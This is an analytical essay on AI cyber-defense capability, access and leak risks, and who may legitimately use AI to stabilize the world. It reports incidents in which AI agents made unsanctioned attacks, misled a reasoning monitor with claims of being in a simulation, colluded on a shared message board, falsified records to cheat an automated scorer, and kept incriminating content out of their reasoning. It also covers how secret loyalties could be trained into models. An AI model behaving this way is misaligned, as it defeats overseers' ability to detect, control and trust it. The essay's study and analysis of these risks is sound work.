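Monitoring can catch some of what restrictions allow. Suppose an agent tries to go beyond its authorized targets in one of every 1,000 tasks, and a monitor catches 99 percent of the attempts. Over 10 million tasks, about 100 attempts get through. This assumes the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, which may not be true. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims about being in a simulation misled the monitor too. If a monitor caught only half the attempts for this reason, 5,000 would get through. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behavior.

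OpenAI has evidence that its models are behaving better. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's results show the opposite trend, but both findings could be correct. A coding task gives a model less reason to attack anything than a hacking test does. AISI's percentages also count completed attacks, so part of the increase may come from Astra being better at completing them.

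Neither set of results reliably shows how Astra behaves in the real world. AISI's main caveat is that the model may have acted differently after detecting signs of a simulation. OpenAI also acknowledges that its own evaluations show less when a model detects that it is being tested.

### What the developers changed and who checked

OpenAI relies first on alignment, with monitoring as an additional layer. For models as capable as Astra, it wants safeguards against the model's own unauthorized actions as well as against malicious users. It isolates these models more strictly during development, monitors everything they do, and tests their alignment before its own staff can use them.

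Part of that monitoring depends on reading the model's written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks without alerting the company's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays a critic's complaint that the company told Congress much the same in a letter it later walked back. Anthropic now admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has added tests based on the incidents and set requirements for outside companies that test its models without safeguards. It also searched Mythos 5's training for the source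 of the biased reasoning but couldn't identify a single cause.

AISI also had to correct its own methods. In October, it published an update on security changes to its tests and the remaining work, followed by an inquiry into why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack.

Outside researchers have learned more about what happened than about whether the fixes work. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and the agreed scope excluded the company's safeguards and planned remedies. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios that the researchers don't believe it deceived them but can't confirm this. Greenblatt (2026) notes in his summary of the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They mostly aimed their attempts to falsify records at the automated scorer.

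Anthropic has given outsiders more access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, six researchers from METR, the nonprofit where Wijk and Cotra work, can use internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish their findings without the company's approval, although it may ask them to remove certain kinds of confidential information. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a company of this kind and will spend most of their time just keeping up.

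METR's November 5 report on Anthropic was about how much AI speeds up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's investigation of the hacking incidents is separate.

The Decoder reports that METR has counted 44 cases of misbehavior by leading companies' AI agents, including escapes from tests, fabricated results and actions against users' wishes. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models and analyze their training data. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last one people get.

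### Which strategies would fail with misaligned AI

Much of Buterin's program would still work. A tested air filter works regardless of the goals of the AI that designed it. Formal proofs also require little trust, because a simple program can check them, but people would have to make sure that the definition of "secure" leaves nothing out.

Buterin's personal AI defenders are more vulnerable, since someone who relies on an AI to point out manipulation can't easily tell whether that AI is manipulating them. His long-term plan to combine people and machines would probably fail, because a person's approval is no longer an independent check if a misaligned AI can influence their thoughts as they form.

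The developers' cyber programs would weaken, but patches that people have checked and installed would keep working even if a developer withdrew the model that found the flaws. Developers could also give customers only reviewed results instead of control of agents. This would slow defenders down, while criminals using open-weight models could continue at full speed. A defender that had already given a misaligned agent control of live systems would be worst off.

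Drexler's proposal would also be weaker but wouldn't fail, as long as its limits held. OpenAI's agents didn't meet his conditions for preventing collusion, which are diverse systems, opposing roles and limited communication. According to Greenblatt, most of the activity came from one internal model, with GPT-5.6 Sol accounting for roughly 5 percent. The agents shared an interest in cheating the scorer. But OpenAI had intended to prevent them from communicating, and more than 50 were still on the same message board within hours of the board's first message.

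The attack also weakens Drexler's argument that bounded tasks give a system little reason to seek power. OpenAI's agents had bounded tasks, yet some joined the attack to obtain credentials or computing infrastructure that could help complete them. Even a service with a short deadline could use other people's computers to meet it. Drexler's strategy would therefore fail without firm limits on what its services can access, even if their tasks were limited.

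The entente fails if alignment fails, because the coalition's advantage consists of the systems it can no longer control. A larger lead would make this worse. If the coalition had 90 percent of the world's AI capability and its systems stopped following orders, everyone else would have only the other 10 percent to resist them with, partly because the coalition had denied its rivals chips. Amodei would reply that a lead gives democracies time to get alignment right, but that time helps only if they notice a problem before giving their systems that much power. Anthropic didn't discover how badly Mythos 5 could behave until after the model had attacked real organizations.

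## Whether defensive capability should be held by few or by many

Even if an AI defender reliably follows orders, somebody has to give them, and Drexler's 2019 report leaves open how many organizations should do so. He expected automation to favor companies with their own research tools and plenty of computing power, but thought strong automation could still happen in many places at once. If progress became very fast, a group with better private tools might pull so far ahead that it held most of the world's capability. Researchers would divide the work into much the same tasks, such as finding software flaws, whether one company ran the AI services or fifty did.

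Drexler also saw policy reasons for each arrangement. Concentrating capabilities makes central control easier, while dividing complementary capabilities among organizations makes them depend on one another and lets each see more of what the others are doing. If one laboratory had the only good model for finding flaws and another had the only good model for turning flaws into attacks, neither could run a large hacking campaign without the other. This differs from what people usually mean by spreading a capability widely, which is giving every organization a copy of everything.

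### One Western project or several

Some plans for governing AI would merge all Western work on AGI into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how that would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, which should reduce the temptation to neglect safety. But competitors also scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible, and a government could regulate the companies' race without merging them. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling computing power might lengthen the West's lead and give it time to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and one large Western project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several small ones.

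Merging AI projects would also have mixed effects on security. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and could get the US government's best protection, but it would attract earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Forethought thinks a merger would make the model's weights harder to steal but give thieves more reason to try, so it would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China.

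The effect on power is much clearer. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose its misconduct, and it wouldn't need to sell its best models to keep up with anyone. It would probably also work more closely with the US government. Its founders could write checks and balances into its rules, but a later government could remove those more easily than a company could remove its competitors.

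Forethought concludes that a merger would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate power, but stresses that it is very uncertain. The conclusion depends partly on its estimate that the chance of doom from misaligned AI is below 10 percent, which it admits is lower than many people's. Someone who thinks the danger is much greater could accept most of the analysis and still want one project, because each additional project is another chance to build a system nobody can control. If each project had an independent 5 percent chance of building one, the chance that at least one of five projects did so would be about 23 percent.

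### What a small group could do with exclusive access

Forethought examined the danger of concentrated power in more detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). Coups have traditionally needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could stop one by refusing. AI systems that do the same work could remove that check.

The report describes three routes to power. Leaders of a government or company could deploy AI systems that obey them personally, even when that means breaking the law. Someone at an AI developer could train a secret loyalty into a model that an army later adopts. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computer systems.

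The report proposes safeguards against each route. Developers would write rules that forbid their models from helping with a coup, whoever gives the order, and auditors would search models for secret loyalties. Several independent parties would get access to the same capabilities and to information about how the developer uses them. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier. The report also recommends strong security, because a thief or an insider who can alter a model can give it a secret loyalty. People who want very few holders also favor strong security.

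Nobody has carried out a coup in this way, so the report describes only how one might happen. But exclusive access already exists for short periods, because a developer has its newest model before anyone else does. Managed access deliberately extends that period for the most dangerous abilities. A model that finds software flaws couldn't take over a country by itself, but it could help a group that had other means.

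### Counting the chances of a leak

People who want few holders worry most about leaks. Suppose each holder has an independent 2 percent chance per year of losing control of a capability, perhaps because a spy copies the model or a thief steals a login. With n holders, the chance that at least one loses it within a year is 1 − 0.98^n. The last column of the table covers six months, which is about as long as a head start in cyber defense seems to last.

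| Holders | Chance of at least one loss in a year | In six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 12 | 21.5% | 11.4% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 39.7% |
| 200 | 98.2% | 86.7% |

A stolen copy of a model's weights can do more harm than a stolen login, because the developer can cancel the login but can't recall the weights. Developers should therefore let far fewer organizations store the weights than use the model over the internet.

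Flaws are also easier to keep secret until people can fix them when few organizations hold the capability. Anthropic explains that, by convention, whoever finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. A single finder can keep to that schedule, but if ten organizations find the same flaw and each independently has a 5 percent chance of publishing early, the chance that at least one will is about 40 percent.

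Claude Mythos Preview reportedly leaked on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg found that a few people in a private Discord chat had gained access, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. One worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess the model's location. They reportedly hadn't used it for attacks, but they still had access two weeks later. Anthropic was investigating and had found no evidence that the intrusion affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

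David Lindner of Contrast Security told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen. He thought thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that every new member made a leak more likely. The table is based on the same reasoning, but the reported leak came through one of Anthropic's own contractors, so it could have happened even if Glasswing had no partners. Lindner's conclusion that China must already have the model is a guess.

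The incident points to a problem with estimating the risk of a leak by counting organizations. If the risk comes from people, one project with fifty times the staff of an ordinary holder is as likely to leak as fifty ordinary holders. And if 200 holders all depend on the same weak contractor, and that contractor is the only possible source of a leak, the chance of a leak stays at 2 percent instead of rising to 98.

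The table also leaves out abuse by a sole holder. Suppose a sole holder has a 1 percent chance per year of using the capability to seize power, and 12 holders would watch each other well enough to prevent this. Going from one holder to 12 raises the chance of a leak by 19.5 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if a seizure of power would be at least about 20 times as bad as a leak. A permanent dictatorship would easily be 20 times as bad as the leak of a hacking model that competitors will match within months, but it might not be 20 times as bad as the leak of a model that can design a pandemic.

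The table also leaves out the defenders who go without protection. With 200 holders, a leak is already almost certain, so admitting another 2,000 raises the chance of one by less than two percentage points and gives 2,000 more organizations a better defense. The expected number of leaks would still rise from 4 a year to 44, and a later leak might reach someone more dangerous than the first one did. Even so, the worst arrangement could be a group so large that a leak is likely but still too small to protect many people.

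### Who was left outside

Most European governments were not initially in Anthropic's group. According to The Decoder, POLITICO spoke with officials from eight national cyber agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with the company, though it had not been able to test the model. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use daily.

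Anthropic agreed at the end of May to admit ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA began testing only about three months later, without the latest version. By then, nearly five months had passed since Glasswing's launch. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months, so although ENISA had joined the group, it had lost most of its head start.

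In June, even Glasswing members temporarily lost access to Mythos 5. After researchers showed that a jailbreak could get past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using both models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. About two weeks later, the government let the company supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for approved US government bodies and Glasswing members on June 30, and Fable 5 for the public the next day.

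The withdrawal is the best evidence so far that a single supplier is a single point of failure. A defender in Ohio lost the model because the government was worried about users abroad. But central control also let the government and Anthropic withdraw a model with a serious weakness and add safeguards before releasing it again, which would have been impossible if its weights had already been public.

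The order still angered some supporters of US allies in Washington. According to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said the government should not have withheld Mythos from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Days before the shutdown, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that technology leaders at American agencies had no clear direction on how to get the model.

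India's experience suggests that access isn't enough if the user doesn't trust the supplier. Its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has received Mythos but is testing it only on small datasets, because it doesn't want to send sensitive government data to servers it doesn't control. The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* also cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency (NSA) use Mythos for offensive operations and had placed engineers inside the NSA. If that is right, a foreign government that scans its systems with Mythos may be giving a list of its weaknesses to a company that works closely with US intelligence. The article doesn't suggest that Anthropic shares such data, but CERT-In can't easily check whether it does.

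Small organizations lack access for a different reason. The security vendor SecurityPal (2026) argues that a small hospital, a school district or a volunteer maintainer can't deal with a large number of security findings as Google can. Giving them all access would increase the number of users and the risk of a leak without making most of them much safer.

### What open models can already do

Keeping Mythos from most people achieves little if they can download something just as good. flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), by a critic of the program, claims that eight out of eight open-weight models, by the critic's own tally, reproduced Mythos Preview's ability to detect flaws. One of them costs 11 cents per million tokens. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) is more cautious. The company tested GPT-5.4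 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are available to the public but not open-weight, on flaws that developers had already patched. It found that the main building blocks were available outside Glasswing, but making them work reliably was still the hard part.

A reader commenting on Schneier's *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026) explained why such tests can mislead. Small models may spot a flaw when shown the right piece of code, but they often report a flaw in the patched version too. Suppose a program has 10,000 pieces of code, of which 10 contain a flaw. A model that catches 90 percent of the flaws and raises a false alarm on 30 percent of the sound pieces will report 9 real flaws and 2,997 false ones. A test made up only of the 10 flawed pieces would show the high catch rate but none of the false alarms.

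Attackers outside the restricted programs therefore probably have a worse tool for searching large codebases, though not a useless one. The gap should shrink as open models improve.

Defenders have reasons to want open weights even when the model is somewhat weaker. CERT-In could run an open-weight model on its own computers and scan everything it has, and no government order could switch the model off. Researchers could also test a developer's claims about it. Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and one of his readers replied that he couldn't know this without the data Anthropic had withheld. With the weights, or at least independent access, they could compare the models themselves.

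Publishing a model gives attackers the same benefits as defenders, and attackers can also train away its refusals. Publishing is therefore easiest to justify when attackers already have an equivalent model, and much harder when the model is clearly ahead of all others.

### Arrangements in between

Anthropic's and OpenAI's access tiers address the complaint that outsiders get nothing. But each developer runs all of its own tiers, so each is still a single point of failure. In June, for example, Anthropic's public and restricted models became unavailable at the same time.

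Having several independent suppliers deals with that problem better. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that while European institutions were pressing Anthropic for Mythos, OpenAI offered its own model to the European Commission. The offer came in a letter from George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the discussions for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* now lists ENISA and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among its users. If each of two suppliers had an independent 5 percent chance of being unavailable on a given day, both would be unavailable on only 0.25 percent of days. But Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, so a single US government order could stop both. A European government that fears such an order needs a supplier outside the United States or a model it can run itself.

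Forethought suggests ways to create more suppliers if one project gets far ahead. A government could make the leader sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best model. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If it grew tenfold a year, the models sold would be about a year behind the leader's best. Alternatively, a merged Western project could limit itself to initial training and safety testing, then share models close to its best with several companies that adapt them and sell access. Both ideas limit a monopoly but create more places from which a thief could steal weights.

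A shared scanning service would help organizations that can't use a model well themselves. A public agency would run the model on software that thousands of hospitals use, check the results and report only real flaws to the developers. The hospitals would get patches without needing access to the model, so one more organization would have access instead of thousands. ENISA and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, have tried something close to this. They reviewed 27 software projects with several models, and maintainers confirmed 95 percent of the 88 possible flaws they assessed, according to OpenAI. The confirmation rate for Anthropic's reports to curl was far lower, though the maintainers were judging different software. Poland's agency, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik's routers. The agency tested the flaws on real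 systems before reporting them, and MikroTik released fixes.

For most cyber defense, this seems a better use of a restricted model than handing out thousands of logins. Anthropic also says it wants to provide common infrastructure and shift its support from finding flaws toward fixing them. A scanning service would have to guard its list of unpatched flaws, as Anthropic does. It also couldn't find mistakes in a hospital's network setup unless the hospital shared the details, and some hospitals will be as reluctant as CERT-In.

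Developers could also publish defensive tools and restrict offensive ones, as DARPA's contest did in part. Publishing gives everyone access to the tools and lets anyone check how well they work. It is hard to decide which tools to publish. Tools that write or test patches are safer to publish than tools that search for flaws. Formal verification tools are probably safer still, because a proof that a program is secure gives an attacker very little useful information, though a failed proof can show where to look for flaws.

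## Who has the right to stabilize the world with AI

Suppose an AI company's model could break into every home router in the world and repair a dangerous flaw before criminals found it. People who argue about such plans often treat three questions as one: whether the company could do it, whether the world would be better off, and whether the company has the right. The routers belong to about a billion households that never agreed to the repair. Even if the repair helped them, the company would need their permission or a very good reason to act without it, just as a neighbor would before picking your lock to fix a burst pipe.

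Drexler, Buterin, Amodei and the AI companies have written much more about the ability to stabilize the world with AI, and the results of doing so, than about who has the right to do it. A strategy that stops people from doing things needs a special right, especially if those people live in another country, while one that only offers people protection may not.

### Four tests for a right to rule

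Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, define legitimacy as the right to rule, which means making rules and using penalties or rewards to get people to follow them. They distinguish having this right from being widely believed to have it, since the public can be mistaken. People have a reason to respect a legitimate institution's rules even when they dislike one of them, much as a club member has agreed to the club's rules as a whole.

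Buchanan and Keohane developed their standards with bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council in mind. A company or coalition that used AI to enforce limits worldwide would rule in much the same sense. Keohane later adapted the standards to places without strong governments or genuine democratic publics, so they can apply beyond formal global institutions.

Three of their criteria concern what an institution does. Minimal moral acceptability means it doesn't persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as the rights to physical security, subsistence and freedom from slavery. Comparative benefit means it provides something people couldn't otherwise get. The case for the institution weakens if a feasible and morally acceptable alternative would do much better without excessive transition costs.

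Institutional integrity means that an institution's conduct roughly matches its declared procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane's example of a failure of integrity is the UN's Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq, while under sanctions, sell oil to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.

They treat accountability separately. It requires standards, information about whether the institution meets them, and someone who can penalize it if it doesn't. Who can impose the penalty also matters. The World Bank has traditionally answered to its biggest donors, which doesn't help a poor country that objects to its rules. Outsiders therefore need a way to challenge the terms of accountability, including who gets to judge.

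Buchanan and Keohane also presume that a global institution needs the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. They don't require every state's consent, because that would give tyrannies a veto. An institution might fail one of their criteria and still be legitimate if it had the means and the will to correct the failure and the alternative were grim enough. Anyone in a hurry to use powerful AI will be tempted to claim this exception.

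### Bostrom's case for acting without general consent

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes an emergency that might justify the exception. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough.

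He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, there is no reliable way to make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

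Deterrence wouldn't be enough, because a few people would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. If one person in a million is like this, there are about 8,000 in the world. A police force that stopped 99 percent of them would miss 80, and each might destroy a city. Bostrom therefore argues for preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to stop them while they are preparing an attack. The surveillance device that Buterin objects to comes from this argument. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

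Policing within countries would fail if a pathogen could escape from even one state that refused to do it. States might also have reasons to use a new weapon first. Bostrom concludes that a general defense would require strong global governance as well. This defense might have to exist before the danger became clear, because a blogger could within days turn a published laboratory result into instructions for an attack. A government could build the surveillance system and leave it mostly unused, but Bostrom acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism".

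Bostrom's argument supports having the ability to stabilize the world, and he notes that this need not mean using "only fully legitimate means". His hypothesis allows for one dominant superpower imposing a plan on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. He doesn't say whether that would be desirable overall, since a world government that fell into bad hands might never allow an alternative.

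The argument is hard to dismiss, but it depends on the probabilities. A surveillance system that removed a 10 percent risk of devastation but added a 5 percent risk of permanent dictatorship would be worth having only if devastation were more than half as bad as the dictatorship. Bostrom's definition of devastation includes disasters from which humanity could recover, so even someone who accepted those odds could reasonably reject the system.

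### Why well-meaning actors act too often

Bostrom had earlier helped explain why an actor should distrust its own judgment that the emergency has come. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can do something that affects everyone. Each member wants to act only if the result would be good for all, but may misjudge the result. The member who most overestimates the benefit is the most likely to act, so the group acts too often even though nobody is selfish.

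Suppose five governments could each use AI to disable every unlicensed data center in the world. Doing this would be harmful, with a true value of −1. Each government's estimate equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A government goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error above 1. The chance of this is p = 15.9 percent. With N governments, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For five governments, that is 57.8 percent.

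Giving every government a veto creates the opposite problem. If disabling the data centers would be beneficial, with a value of +1, each government has a 15.9 percent chance of wrongly judging it harmful. At least one of the five would block it 57.8 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The table compares the two rules with a simple majority vote.

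| Rule for five governments | Chance that a harmful act (−1) goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial act (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can act | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| A majority must agree | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| All must agree | 0.01% | 42.2% |

A majority vote does well in both cases, but only because the errors are independent. If all five governments asked the same AI model for advice and adopted its estimate, they would all make the same mistake. The chance of a harmful act would be 15.9 percent under every rule. Governments that want to check one another's judgment therefore need different sources of advice as well as separate votes.

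Actors who can't consult one another can still be more cautious. In a version of the model where the act's true value is uncertain, Bostrom and colleagues find that each of four actors should go ahead only if its estimate is above about 1, instead of above 0. The chance that someone carries out an act worth −1 then falls from about 50 percent to 9 percent. An act worth +1 would still go ahead about 94 percent of the time, so the extra caution rarely blocks such an act.

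*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the curse doesn't affect all agents, because those who correctly allow for it can avoid it. That is true, but they need to know roughly how many others could act and how unreliable everyone's estimates are, which is difficult when AI projects are secretive. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. People who defied a consensus have sometimes done a lot of good.

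In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium might produce a chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. After the war began, he feared a German bomb and told colleagues, and this set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether he was wrong to speak. A government that uses AI against a rival could likewise overestimate its rival's progress and have much less time to discover the mistake.

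### One decisive act or many smaller ones

Some people who fear uncontrolled AI have proposed a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to put the world on a safer course. A common example is one laboratory using its AI to destroy everyone else's AI chips. In 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that merely intending such an act is dangerous. Other laboratories would fear the plan and hurry to carry out their own first. The laboratory would also need employees willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its chief executive would have to worry about what those employees might do to the company. Drexler rejected control by a single powerful agent partly because it could provoke a first strike.

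Critch preferred a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each bring about part of the change. He imagined a much more secure internet with devices that could shut down equipment running rogue AI. Different companies and states would design the devices, build them and install them in their own territory. They could notice mistakes along the way, and no single institution would have to change the world at once.

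Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, asked who would run the devices and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. If the plan works only when every country participates, a hundred institutions may coerce the last holdout just as a single institution would. Dividing the work among many institutions makes abuse by a single actor less likely, but it doesn't give the group the right to control people outside it.

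A process may also take too long. Suppose a pivotal act has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, while a process has a 5 percent chance but takes two years longer. If the world faces a 10 percent risk of another disaster in each of those years, the total risk with the process is about 23 percent (1 − 0.95 × 0.9^2), which is higher than with the pivotal act. If the annual risk is 5 percent, the total is only about 14 percent. Critch's approach is therefore better unless the danger is very close, and the people planning a pivotal act are poorly placed to judge that alone.

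### What voluntary adoption can justify

Most of Buterin's program doesn't require a right to rule, because someone who buys an air filter or runs an AI that checks messages for manipulation isn't making anyone else obey. This part of d/acc easily meets the test of minimal moral acceptability. It also has the simplest form of accountability, since users control the technology and can switch it off if it doesn't work.

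Comparative benefit is less certain because, as in Buterin's outbreak story, voluntary measures work only if enough people adopt them. Filters have an advantage over surveillance because they protect people from a pathogen without anyone having to find the 8,000 would-be attackers, but they wouldn't help against Bostrom's battery-powered bomb. If such a weapon existed, a purely voluntary defense would probably fail, and Buterin would have to choose between some coercion and a great many deaths.

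Publishing AI models also fits poorly with the appeal to voluntary adoption, because victims of attacks that use an open-weight model never chose that risk. Any one developer can publish, and the decision is irreversible, so this is a clear case of the unilateralist's curse. If 20 developers could each publish a model, and the true value of publishing it were −1, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 97 percent.

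Buterin's liability rules would bind owners who didn't want them, but legislatures would have to pass them and courts would apply them. Voters could overrule the legislature at the next election. Integrity is harder to assess because d/acc is a movement with few procedures of its own, so each project has to be judged separately. For example, X runs Community Notes and could change the system against its users' wishes.

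### Democratic at home, unelected abroad

The entente's claim to the right to stabilize the world rests on its members being democracies. Their citizens can vote their leaders out, which gives the coalition a good claim to rule them but a much weaker claim to rule everyone else. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia together have about 1.1 billion of the world's about 8.2 billion people. Buchanan and Keohane warn that democracies tend to disregard foreigners' interests because their governments answer to their own voters.

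Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an opinion piece from the American left, argues that Amodei confuses how a country treats its citizens with how it treats other countries. It says the United States has been more aggressive abroad than China, and criticizes Amodei's 2026 essay for never mentioning the United Nations. Readers can reject its comparison of the two countries and still accept the distinction, since a democracy can start an unjust war and its elections do little for the foreigners it bombs.

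The coalition can do some things without a right to rule. A country that refuses to sell its chips is deciding what to do with its own goods. But if it threatened to cut off supply in order to control who could rent a computer in Brazil or Indonesia, it would come much closer to ruling people there. Brazil and Indonesia are democracies, so the coalition couldn't dismiss their objections as coming from tyrants.

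Amodei wants limits on what democracies do with AI. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he thinks they should use it for defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a government's own people. Because AI could create situations that existing American law doesn't cover, he wants new legislation to protect civil liberties, or even a constitutional amendment.

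He treats fully autonomous weapons and AI systems that plan strategy as harder cases, because both could help defend a democracy. He worries most that there would be too few "fingers on the button". A handful of people might control an army of drones, with no human soldiers who could stop a coup by refusing orders.

These limits would help the entente meet the tests of minimal moral acceptability and integrity, since a coalition that claims to defend freedom shouldn't spy on its own citizens. They would do little for people outside the coalition, because they would still allow the intelligence operations that Amodei wants against autocracies, including an "information war". People in China, for example, couldn't vote on that campaign or challenge it in court.

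Amodei can reply that the shopkeeper has no vote in China's government either, and that an autocratic victory would be worse for her. This argument compares benefits, and it may well be right. But the coalition also has to compare itself with other feasible arrangements, such as limits on AI that both sides can verify.

Voters, legislatures and courts in the member countries can overrule the entente, but outsiders currently have no way to do so short of retaliation. The coalition could strengthen its claim to legitimacy without giving autocracies a veto if it published restrictions before they took effect, explained the reasons and answered outside objections first. Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting a similar procedure from domestic administrative law. The procedure would help little with secret operations, where abuse is also hardest to detect.

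### Companies that decide because they know most

AI companies usually justify their role by appealing to urgency and expertise. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic knew more than anyone else about what Mythos Preview could do and had to decide quickly who would get it. A company has a right to withhold its own product, but deciding the order in which the world's banks, hospitals and governments can defend themselves is a more public kind of power, even if the company never wanted it.

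Technical expertise qualifies a company to make only part of the decision. Anthropic's researchers can judge whether a model is able to attack a power grid, but they have no special knowledge of whether a Polish water utility should have to wait behind an American bank. Buchanan and Keohane criticize "duty dumping", the assumption that an institution has a duty to do something merely because it has the resources and nobody else is doing it. It would be a similar mistake to conclude that a company has the right to decide because it has the model.

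Amodei is wary of using urgency to justify coercion. He supports voluntary steps by companies but wants government rules to be simple and limited for now, since they also bind people who doubt the dangers and might be right. He thinks the attitude that no action is too extreme when humanity is at stake leads to backlash. He also thinks stronger evidence of imminent danger may eventually justify stronger action. Who evaluates that evidence matters a lot, because a company that did so alone would face the unilateralist's curse.

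Programs that find and patch flaws meet Buchanan and Keohane's minimal standard of moral acceptability and offer a plausible benefit, but they do worse on accountability. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car. By that standard, Anthropic has made progress by publishing its record of flaws in open-source software and giving METR's researchers access to internal tools. But outside inspectors can only advise a model's buyers, and the people it might harm often aren't among them.

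### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government has more power than any other outsider to overrule an American AI company, and in 2026 the Pentagon tried to. Anthropic had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and its models ran on classified networks, according to The Decoder. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

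In late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued, and the early court rulings were mixed. Still, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for approved government bodies at the end of June.

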